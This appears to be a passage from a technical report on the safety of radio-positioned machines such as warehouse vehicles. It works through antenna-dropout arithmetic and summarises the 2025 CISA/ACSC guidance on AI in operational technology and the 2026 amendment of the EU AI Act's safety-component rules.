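*Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2017) lists better remedies that the authority was exploring: shielding for the antenna, a backup antenna and an improved way of transmitting the signals. All three would reduce how often the fallback is needed without making it less strict. Khaw added that newer lines had enough redundancy to avoid the problem.

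A backup antenna could help the warehouse vehicle in the same way. Suppose the vehicle receives ten positions a second, loses 5% of them at random and stops after three losses in a row. It would stop unnecessarily about four times an hour. If a backup antenna cut the losses to 1%, the vehicle would stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours, with no increase in its stopping distance. A single faulty transmitter like the one on PV46 could still stop every vehicle in the building at once, so a safety case should also cover how staff would find the transmitter and what the vehicles would do in the meantime.

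### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK took part. The guidance is voluntary and sets out four principles for operators of critical infrastructure:

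1. Understand the risks of AI, train staff and use secure development practices.
2. Check whether AI is the right tool for the task, and manage data, vendors and integration.
3. Set up governance, and test AI systems before and after they enter service.
4. Build in human oversight and failsafes.

It is firmest about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For AI in general, it advises operators to limit active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also says humans remain responsible for safety, and systems should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

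Human approval is too slow to protect the warehouse vehicle at the crossing. The vehicle travels 3.5 m, its entire stopping allowance, in the 1.75 seconds that an earlier example allowed for a driver's reaction. For fast control loops, the useful human decisions come earlier, such as setting the speed limit or approving a software update. The guidance partly reflects this by suggesting safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points where a person can step in.

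It covers sensor accuracy in much less detail. It treats sensor data mainly as something to collect, protect and use for training, and recommends that staff check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings. It doesn't discuss jamming, spoofing or radio measurements, or explain how large a position error to allow for, how quickly to detect one or how to tell whether a second sensor is independent. The agencies acknowledge the related problem that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing.

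### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI, including risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also changed which law applies to machines.

| Use of the AI safety component | How the duties apply | Date |
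|---|---|---|
| Running critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the electricity supply | Directly under the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts, if they need an outside safety assessment | Directly under the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machines, including factory robots | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, trains, marine equipment and drones | Through the laws for each sector | No general date |

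Most of the machines that act on radio measurements are in the last two rows. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* says that the AI Act treats many components of automated cars as high-risk. That classification is correct, but most of the Act's requirements don't apply to these components directly. In aviation, for instance, the European Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components.

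The same amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't count. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational safety body, gives an automatic anti-collision device in a machine as an example of a safety component. A program that chooses the shortest route for a warehouse vehicle probably wouldn't count, unless a bad route could send the vehicle into an area where people work.

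Another clause covers products that need an outside assessment only because they could interfere with other users of the radio spectrum. That requirement alone no longer makes their AI high-risk. The exemption applies only if the interference doesn't affect health and safety, so the manufacturer of a transmitter that could blind a safety radar could hardly rely on it.

For systems that fall directly under the Act, the duties generally apply to those sold before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line. Regular software updates make it hard to tell when a design has changed significantly, because retraining a network on new radar data can change which objects it detects without changing how the product looks.
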